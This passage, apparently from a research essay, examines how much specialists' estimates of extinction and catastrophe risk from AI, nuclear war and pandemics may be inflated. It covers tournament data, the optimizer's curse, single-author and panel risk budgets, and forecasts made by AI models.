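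### How far to trust the shares

The shares are less reliable than the ranks, because the medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median total risk. If three forecasters each give 10% to a different hazard and 0.1% to the other two, the median for every hazard is 0.1%. Those medians add up to 0.3%, although each forecaster thinks the total risk is about 10%.

The tournament also asked directly about extinction from any cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' answer was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The medians in the table add up to only 4.55% and 0.46%. The correction raises AI's share from 66% to 82% if the total is the sum of the medians, but lowers it from 50% to 38% if the total is the direct answer. Using the direct answer also has a flaw, since the 6% comes from experts in every field and the 3% for AI comes only from AI specialists.

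The rise to 82% also depends on the hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens, the least reliable number in the tournament. According to Williams, the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from these pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament. With their earlier estimate of roughly 0.1%, AI's corrected share would be about 69%, almost the same as before the correction.

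Other ways of counting affect the catastrophe ranking more. Adding natural pandemics to engineered ones raises the superforecasters' figure for biological catastrophe to 1.8%, almost enough to put AI third. Williams and colleagues, however, found a fivefold gap on nuclear catastrophe in 2024. Dividing the nuclear specialists' 8% by five instead of two gives 1.6%, which puts AI first again at 2.13%. But their survey used a much lower death toll, so the fivefold gap may not apply to a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

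Using experts from other fields as the baseline raises AI's lead on extinction from 5.5 to about 10.5, though their shared worry about AI may be mistaken too.

Hadshar reports a more sceptical baseline from the fifth of AI specialists who best predicted other people's answers. Their median for extinction was 0.24%, about one twelfth of the median for all AI specialists and less than half of the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. AI would lose first place if we corrected only its figure. But the group had only five people, and a fair comparison would have to select nuclear specialists in the same way, which would leave two or three of the 13 in the tournament.

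### Stronger selection in AI

The measured factors could mislead if outsiders are closer to the truth about one hazard than another. AI's true factor may be larger because recruitment inflates estimates more where opinions differ more, as they do about AI. In the selection model, a correlation of 0.3 between worry and career choice in both fields inflates the AI figure about twice as much as the nuclear one.

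That is well short of the 5.5 needed. To reach 5.5, the correlation would have to be about 0.7 in both fields. AI specialists would then have given about 120 times the typical outsider's figure, and nuclear specialists about 22 times. In fact, AI specialists gave about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and nuclear specialists about seven times.

Selection could still remove AI from first place if it were much stronger in AI than in nuclear policy. That is plausible, because people come to nuclear policy from the armed forces, diplomacy and physics, whereas much of AI safety exists because its founders feared a catastrophe. In the extreme case, the nuclear specialists' whole gap with the superforecasters comes from knowledge and the AI specialists' from error, so nuclear war stays at 0.55% and AI falls to 0.38%. If the nuclear figure is exactly right, error has to account for at least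 82% of the AI gap, on a logarithmic scale, for AI to lose first place. That is possible, but it means trusting the nuclear specialists almost completely and the AI specialists hardly at all, even though the superforecasters disagreed with both by nearly the same factor.

### The optimizer's curse

The hazard at the top of a list is likely to be overestimated even if everyone who estimated it was honest and unbiased. Suppose an analyst rates ten equally dangerous hazards and makes a random error on each. The hazard with the largest upward error will come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for business decisions. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

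For catastrophic risks, a simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the logarithms of the true probabilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation called the spread, and the errors follow another with a standard deviation called the error, both in powers of ten. Then, on average:

log10(overestimate of the top hazard) = c × error² ÷ √(error² + spread²)

Here c is how far the highest of several draws from a normal curve usually lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is about 0.85 for three hazards, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The fraction appears because an estimate can be high either through error or because the hazard really is dangerous, and only the first part is an overestimate. If the true probabilities have a spread of 1, the top hazard's typical inflation factor is:

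| Typical error in each estimate | 3 hazards | 10 hazards | 100 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| About threefold (0.5 powers of ten) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold (1 power of ten) | 4 | 12 | 59 |
| Hundredfold (2 powers of ten) | 33 | 570 | 31,000 |

With a hundred hazards and hundredfold errors, the estimate for the top hazard is 31,000 times too high. Most of that comes from the size of the assumed error. With threefold errors and everything else unchanged, the factor falls to under 4. The overestimate also shrinks as the hazards' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper's simulations. In the model above, doubling the spread of true values reduces the factor for a hundred hazards and tenfold errors from 59 to about 13.

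Forecasters disagree by between one and two powers of ten, but that doesn't show how large their errors are. If 29 AI specialists each made an independent hundredfold error, their median would usually be within about a factor of three of the truth, because errors in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The hazard ranked first out of a hundred would then be overestimated only about threefold. If the specialists all read the same books and believe the same mistaken argument, their median is no better than one person's guess, and the larger overestimates are possible again. They could even agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A survey of opinions can't show whether the specialists' errors are independent or shared.

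The curse still applies to a person who estimates only AI risk. Researchers ask people for the probability of extinction from AI, and not from honeybee collapse, largely because earlier lists put AI near the top. If those lists contain a mistake that later forecasters also make, the later forecasts are wrong in the same way.

For the ranking, though, the curse is less of a threat than the large factors suggest. The usual remedy is a Bayesian one, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler also used. It moves every estimate part of the way towards the average for hazards of its kind:

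corrected log = average log + weight × (estimated log − average log)

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

If the error is equally large for every hazard, the same weight applies to every estimate. The correction then moves the highest estimate the most but leaves it the highest. With a weight of one half, AI's extinction estimate falls from 5.5 times that of nuclear war to 2.3 times.

AI can lose first place this way only if its estimate is less reliable than the others, which is quite plausible. Suppose that the typical hazard has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, that the spread is 1, and that the errors are as large as the disagreement in the tournament, 1.7 powers of ten for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war:

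| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' median | 3% | 0.55% |
| Weight | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.043% | 0.061% |
| Average probability, allowing for remaining uncertainty | 0.31% | 0.26% |

Nuclear war moves ahead of AI in the third row, which gives the middle of the range of probabilities that remain plausible. AI is ahead again in the fourth row, which gives the average of those probabilities. The average is higher than the middle because a small chance that the risk is large raises it a lot. Someone who thinks a hazard is equally likely to have a probability of 0.001% or 1% should plan as though it were about 0.5%, though the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.03%. Averaging raises AI's figure more because its range is wider.

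The ranking also depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the spread is 2 instead of 1, AI is already ahead in the third row, by 0.27% to 0.22%. If we estimate the errors from the nuclear specialists' disagreement, which was slightly larger about nuclear war than about AI, there is little reason to correct AI more strongly. The curse is a good reason to expect the top estimate to be too high, but a weak reason to rank nuclear war above AI.

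### Why the least understood hazard comes first

The researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. He noticed that people who study existential risk worry most about the hazards that are hardest to analyse. Toby Ord, whose estimates put AI first, called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

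Garfinkel's explanation starts with a sensible person first hearing about various hazards. For a few of these, the person might reasonably see a 10% chance that the hazard is a truly major one. If so, there is about a 90% chance that learning much more would make the person less worried. Climate change is easy to learn about because researchers can use tested models, records of past temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. Researchers studying AI have had to use abstract arguments about "intelligence" and "objectives", loose analogies, today's systems as a guide to very different future ones, and the single example of human evolution. Evidence can therefore reduce people's initial worry about climate change, while their worry about AI stays near where it started.

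Garfinkel compares this to choosing between two slot machines, each with a 90% chance of never paying and a 10% chance of always paying. You can call the manufacturer about the first machine because it has a model number, but the second has no markings. Most likely you will learn that the first never pays, and will still give the second a 10% chance. The second machine is then the better bet, although you had no reason to prefer it at the start.

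Suppose there are five hazards, each with a 10% chance of being a major one, and researchers can settle the question for all of them except AI. The chance that the other four all turn out to be minor is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So about two times out of three, AI will come first only because nobody could rule it out as a major hazard.

This explains how AI could come first without being unusually dangerous, but it doesn't show that anyone has overrated it. In the example, 10% is the right estimate given the evidence, so its inflation factor is 1. Better-informed people will later think the worry was excessive nine times out of ten, but it will still have been justified. The argument also can't explain why specialists gave AI a higher number than superforecasters did, because it applies equally to superforecasters, who have no better evidence about AI than anyone else.

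Commenters on the post questioned the 10% starting figure. One commenter could think of many things that might briefly seem like a huge threat, and expected almost all of them to turn out harmless. If further study lowers the estimate to 1% for 99% of such hazards and raises it to 100% for the rest, the right starting figure is only about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant 10% for the most plausible hazards, and that something like honeybee collapse should start below 1%.

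Another objection was that, with enough slot machines, somebody would eventually find one known to pay and could ignore the unmarked one. Garfinkel accepted this. The argument works only if there are just a few serious candidates, perhaps nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. A third commenter thought that building something more powerful than humans is alarming enough by itself, and that even a 50% starting figure might be reasonable. Garfinkel had already said that the argument doesn't apply to people who find the case for AI risk close to decisive.

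Garfinkel's argument and the optimizer's curse both start from the unusual uncertainty about AI. The curse is a reason to lower a very uncertain estimate, whereas Garfinkel argues that a hazard can deserve concern because it is uncertain. The two are compatible if the forecaster has already allowed for the estimate's unreliability, as in the last row of the table above. Whether AI specialists did that before answering 3% is unknown.

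### If superforecasters are too low on AI

The analysis so far assumes that the superforecasters are roughly right. Their forecasts may be too low for AI in particular, since they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. A higher AI figure would only add to AI's lead on extinction, but it could move AI ahead of nuclear war on catastrophe, where the superforecasters put nuclear war at 4% and AI at 2.13%. If their nuclear figure is right and the AI figure should be at least twice theirs, AI ranks first for both outcomes.

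Hadshar reports a post-tournament survey that shows how much their estimate depended on the speed of AI progress. In it, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI specialists answered questions about extinction by 2100 on two assumptions. One was that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that would change the world as much) arrives by 2070. The other was that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by then.

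| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the cause, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Any cause, general AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Any cause, very fast growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The gap between AI specialists and superforecasters shrinks by about two thirds when both groups assume an economic boom, though the comparison is rough because the last two questions didn't specify AI as the cause. The groups disagreed about how likely a boom was. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI specialists gave a 25% chance of a year with economic growth above 15% before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

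The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060. If that means at least an even chance of general AI by 2070, the 1% risk they gave if general AI arrives by then contributes 0.5% on its own, more than twice their overall figure of 0.225%. Raising their catastrophe figure for AI in the same proportion takes it from 2.13% to about 4.7%, just above nuclear war. The specialists' answers have the same problem to a smaller degree. They expected such a system by 2046, and half of their 6% conditional risk is 3%, which is higher than their overall figure of 2%.

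This is more a suggestive calculation than a correction. The two questions defined advanced AI differently, and part of the 1% comes from causes other than AI. The tournament's forecasters also raised the possibility that faster AI progress might make nuclear war more likely, in which case the nuclear figure would have to go up too. But nuclear war ranks first on catastrophe by a factor of less than two, and nobody can measure these risks that precisely.

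### What an equal discount still changes

A discount that applies equally to all hazards matters to a government choosing between preventing extinction and building hospitals, though not to someone choosing only among the hazards. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates often assume these risks are large enough to matter, without anyone stating the figure they start from.

If a $10 billion programme removed one hundredth of the total risk of extinction by 2100, the experts' 6% estimate would imply a fall of 0.06 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 4.8 million lives on average, at about $2,100 each. Under the superforecasters' 1% estimate, the same programme would save 800,000 lives at $12,500 each. If a health programme could save lives for $5,000 each, extinction prevention would be the better use of money under the experts' estimate but not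 under the superforecasters'. The decision changes once the inflation factor passes 2.4, even though the ranking of the hazards stays the same.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will value the programme much more, and discounting the risk by a factor of six, or even a thousand, may not change their decision. The discount also matters less for catastrophe, where the two groups' totals were 20% and 9%.

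Hadshar reports that both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, and of the time of 100 new researchers, despite their disagreement about the size of the risk. After the tournament, when the superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second. They may have thought that AI was getting too little money at the time, even if it deserved less than nuclear war overall. None of the three questions let participants spend the money or time on anything except catastrophic risks, so we can't tell from the answers whether either group thought the total risk was high enough to justify the spending.

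## Which risk budgets rest on specialists' estimates of their own field

Dividing an estimate by an inflation factor makes sense only if the people who gave it study that hazard. The specialists' medians from the 2022 tournament meet that condition, but many of the risk budgets that charities and philosophers quote do not. An own-field effect enters each kind of budget differently, so each kind needs a different check:

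| Kind of budget | Who gives the figures | Where an own-field effect can enter | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | Each hazard's own specialists | Every entry, each with its own inflation factor | Ask specialists from other fields |
| Single-author | One person | The hazards closest to that person's work | Compare other authors |
| Common-panel | One group, for every hazard | Each entry, depending on how many of the group study that hazard | Give more weight to people who did well on questions with known answers |
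| AI-model | AI systems, for every hazard | The specialists' writing that the models learned from | Train a model without published estimates |

### Figures collected field by field

In a stacked budget, nuclear specialists supply the nuclear figure, AI specialists the AI figure, and so on. The tournament asked all of them about the same outcomes, but more often the compiler takes the figures from separate papers. The choice of paper can then affect a figure more than the profession's tendency to estimate high or low.

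*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. It found that people who study existential risk often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. One popular figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others. Volcanologists often consider it pessimistic, so asking a broad range of them would have produced a lower number.

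Two estimates of the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it then spreads outside. The high estimate came from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had called for a moratorium on such work, and the low one from Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments. All three are specialists, so "the specialists' estimate" could mean either number.

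Some of the risk figures that people quote are not forecasts. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century, solely to determine how much to discount the welfare of future generations. Aird (2020) left the figure out for that reason when compiling a database of existential-risk estimates, but other writers have quoted it alongside expert forecasts.

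The natural way to check a budget built from specialists' estimates of their own fields is to ask specialists from other fields. In the tournament, doing so lowered the estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war more than the estimate for AI. Someone compiling a budget from published papers can't make this check, because specialists rarely publish estimates of risks outside their own field.

### One author's judgment

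Toby Ord published the best-known single-author risk budget in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. It gives his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord counts extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia as such catastrophes.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 |
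| Other human-made hazards, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

Ord reviewed the evidence on each hazard and then gave his own best guess, so some of his estimates have much stronger evidence behind them than others. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* reports that astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and that Ord puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Ord kept his figure for nuclear war low because he knew of no established way for an all-out war with current arsenals to lead to human extinction. He also assumed that people would respond to the growing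 dangers, and writes that his estimates would otherwise have been substantially higher.

Ord's AI figure of about 1 in 10 rests partly on specialists' forecast of progress in their field. He started from AI researchers' view that AI had about an even chance of surpassing humans at almost every task within the century, a forecast that has since turned out to be too slow if anything. He himself put the chance of catastrophe, if that happened, at about 1 in 5. Raising the even chance to near certainty, without changing his own estimate, would double his overall figure to about 1 in 5.

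Ord was far more worried about engineered pandemics than some biosecurity researchers were. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from such a pathogen extremely unlikely. Aird's database lists their figure for existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism as 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% over a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 175 times that. Even if biosecurity specialists overrate the risk, reducing Ord's estimate by the same factor would correct for an error he didn't get from them.

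A single author's general pessimism multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it can't change their order, but an interest in one field can. The Trajectory's *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape* introduces Ord as a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, so AI is now the hazard closest to his work. That interest would have to have inflated his AI estimate threefold for the figure without the inflation to equal his estimate for engineered pandemics, and a hundredfold for it to equal his estimate for nuclear war.

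Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and he warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the AI estimate is three times too high and the pandemic estimate three times too low, the two risks swap places. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even this margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" included people deliberately misusing AI systems that work as intended.

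The rows for unforeseen and other hazards make up 28% of the sum of the entries. Nobody can specialise in an unforeseen hazard, so the objection about specialists doesn't apply to those rows.

Ord returned to the figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new ones. He said climate risk had gone down, as the world had moved away from the highest emissions path and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had gone up, as Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last big arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire. Pandemic and AI risks had changed in both directions. In AI, competition between companies had become more intense, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. Ord mostly rounds to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of these changes was large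 enough to alter a figure.

We can't tell from one person's risk budget how much of it reflects the evidence and how much reflects the person, so the only check is to compare it with someone else's. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a close colleague of Ord's, put total existential risk this century at 1%, compared with Ord's 1 in 6. Evidently, people who share a field and friends can still differ widely in how pessimistic they are.

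In response to Ord, the critic James Fodor estimated the risk at 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics. He asked readers not to take these numbers very seriously, and his AI figure covered only one route to disaster. Though far more sceptical than Ord, he still put AI first, with a risk 250 times that of engineered pandemics, compared with three times in Ord's list.

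### One panel for every hazard

Asking the same people about everything removes one difficulty, since every entry then contains the same mixture of temperaments. In July 2008 a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford tried this with an informal questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians:

| Cause, by 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
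|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, AI tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of human extinction, though few people now rank those weapons near the top. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave all of nanotechnology only a 0.01% chance of ending civilisation for good within a century. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating their results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

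They don't say how many people answered or what those people worked on. That matters because an own-field effect distorts a common panel even when it is equally strong in every field. If a share s of the panel studies a hazard, and each of those people gives k times the figure they would otherwise give, the panel's geometric mean rises by a factor of

k^s

Suppose half the people in a group study AI, a tenth study nuclear war, and everyone triples their estimate of their own hazard. The group's geometric mean rises by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, for AI and 3^0.1, or about 1.1, for nuclear war. The ratio of the AI figure to the nuclear figure therefore grows by about half, although both professions exaggerate equally. In a stacked budget, the same exaggeration would leave that ratio unchanged.

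LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, is an extreme case because the institute chose its experts for their knowledge of AI. In the spring of 2026, they put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, and of one caused by AI at 5%. The institute also calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

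The tournament gave two estimates of AI specialists' own-field effect, factors of 1.5 and 3.1. If LEAP's experts have the same tendency, and the other 5 percentage points of their total need no correction, adjusting for the effect lowers AI's share from half to 40% with the smaller factor and to about a quarter with the larger.

A panel of generalists avoids relying on specialists' estimates of their own field, but it can be very small. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published estimates for a range of events that could lead to an existential catastrophe. For accidents with biology or chemistry, three forecasters gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, which the group combined into 2.6%. Without the 10% estimate, the combined figure would have been about 1.3%.

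### Weighting people by their record

When individual answers are available, a panel's organisers can give more weight to the people who judge uncertainty well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the standard way of doing this. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. Each expert then gets a weight:

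weight = calibration × information

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, so experts gain nothing by making them very wide. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the final answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' estimates.

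The method penalizes poor calibration heavily. If one expert's ranges miss the truth on 3 of 20 questions and another's miss on 10, with the truth falling sometimes above and sometimes below the range, their calibration scores are about 0.8 and 0.0001. The second expert's estimates therefore get almost no weight, however distinguished the expert is.

Weighting specialists and superforecasters by their accuracy would probably do little to the tournament's figures. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that have resolved. Giving each group equal weight, as if it were one expert, puts the probability of AI extinction at 1.7% and nuclear extinction at 0.31%. Both are a little over half the specialists' own medians, and the AI figure is still about 5.4 times the nuclear one. When two probabilities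 are averaged directly with equal weights, the result can't fall below half the higher estimate, even if the lower one comes from an accurate sceptic.

The test questions also have to resemble the real question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that an insurer can predict accidents from the records of similar drivers, whereas extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. If someone forecasts benchmark scores well, their estimate of whether humans will stay in control of AI may still deserve no extra weight.

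### Forecasts by AI models

The newest budgets come from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of the models' forecasts.

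At launch there were four models, chosen for their scores on an index of general capability with no more than one from each model family: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians from 10 September for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause | AI's share |
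|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The models' forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

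This is only part of a risk budget, because nuclear war and climate change have no separate entries. The dashboard covers epidemics and cyberattacks, but at much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Readers can therefore use the table to compare AI with everything else combined, but not to rank all the risks.

AI models' forecasts resemble those of specialists more than those of outsiders, even though a model has no career to protect and never chose a field out of fear. The models' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3%, almost the same as the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

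Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a reason to suspect that estimates are borrowed. He asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Nine tenths of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine tenths of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers mostly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by later training.

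If so, 241 models are far fewer than 241 opinions. When the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r with one another, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models provide about as much information as two independent models. The narrow range of their answers is then a sign of shared reading and is weak evidence of their accuracy.

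Simple copying explains one of Kauk's results less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. They may be better at judging what such systems can do, or at reproducing the published estimates. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its answer.

The models do have a record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they matched superforecasters in July 2026 on a test the Institute runs. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Even if the models are now better at short-range questions, their long-range risk estimates resemble those of AI specialists.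 Among humans, short-range accuracy has not so far shown whose long-range estimates to trust.

Kauk suggests testing this directly by training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still produce 10%. A cheaper test would be to ask current models about every hazard in the tournament. If their nuclear figures resemble nuclear specialists' and their pathogen figures resemble biosecurity specialists', they are reproducing what each field has written about itself. Their figures would then form a stacked budget, with all its inflation factors, that looks like the work of one impartial forecaster.

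### Checking the decision instead of the number

How much a budget's risk estimates need correcting depends on what the budget is for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that someone weighing costs against benefits needs accurate probabilities, while someone choosing which hazard to work on first may only need to rank the hazards by probability. Ezra Karger advises running a decision with both the specialists' and the superforecasters' figures to see whether the result changes. This test works for every kind of budget and doesn't require knowing how much the specialists overestimate the risk.

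Whether to speed up science is a decision that passes this test in one form and fails it in another. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science does more good than harm. It makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it also brings forward the time when small groups could engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Leaving that danger aside, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

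He took his estimates of the danger from the 2022 tournament. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high.

| What the danger includes | With specialists' forecasts | With superforecasters' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths, but no end to civilisation | Speed up science | Speed up science |
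| Extinction, if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare | Don't speed it up, in one version of the model | Speed it up, unless the future is worth vastly more |

The twentyfold disagreement makes no difference in the first row. Faster science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year (12 million at today's population), and both groups expect far fewer deaths.

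In the second row, whether to support faster science depends on whose forecasts are used. The expected loss from extinction is its probability multiplied by the value of the future. If the specialists' probability makes faster science not worth the risk once the future is worth 100 years of present welfare, the superforecasters' probability, which is 140 times lower, raises that threshold to roughly 14,000 years. If overrating by the specialists explains half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the threshold is about 1,200 years. Somebody who values the future at 5,000 years of present welfare would therefore support faster science on the superforecasters' figures but oppose it on the specialists' figures or the halfway ones.

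Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The specialists' extinction forecast in the tournament came from only seven people, and nobody has yet asked the larger group surveyed in 2025 for one. That group's forecast would do more to settle Clancy's question than better estimates of ordinary bioterrorism, which both specialists and superforecasters already put well below his threshold.
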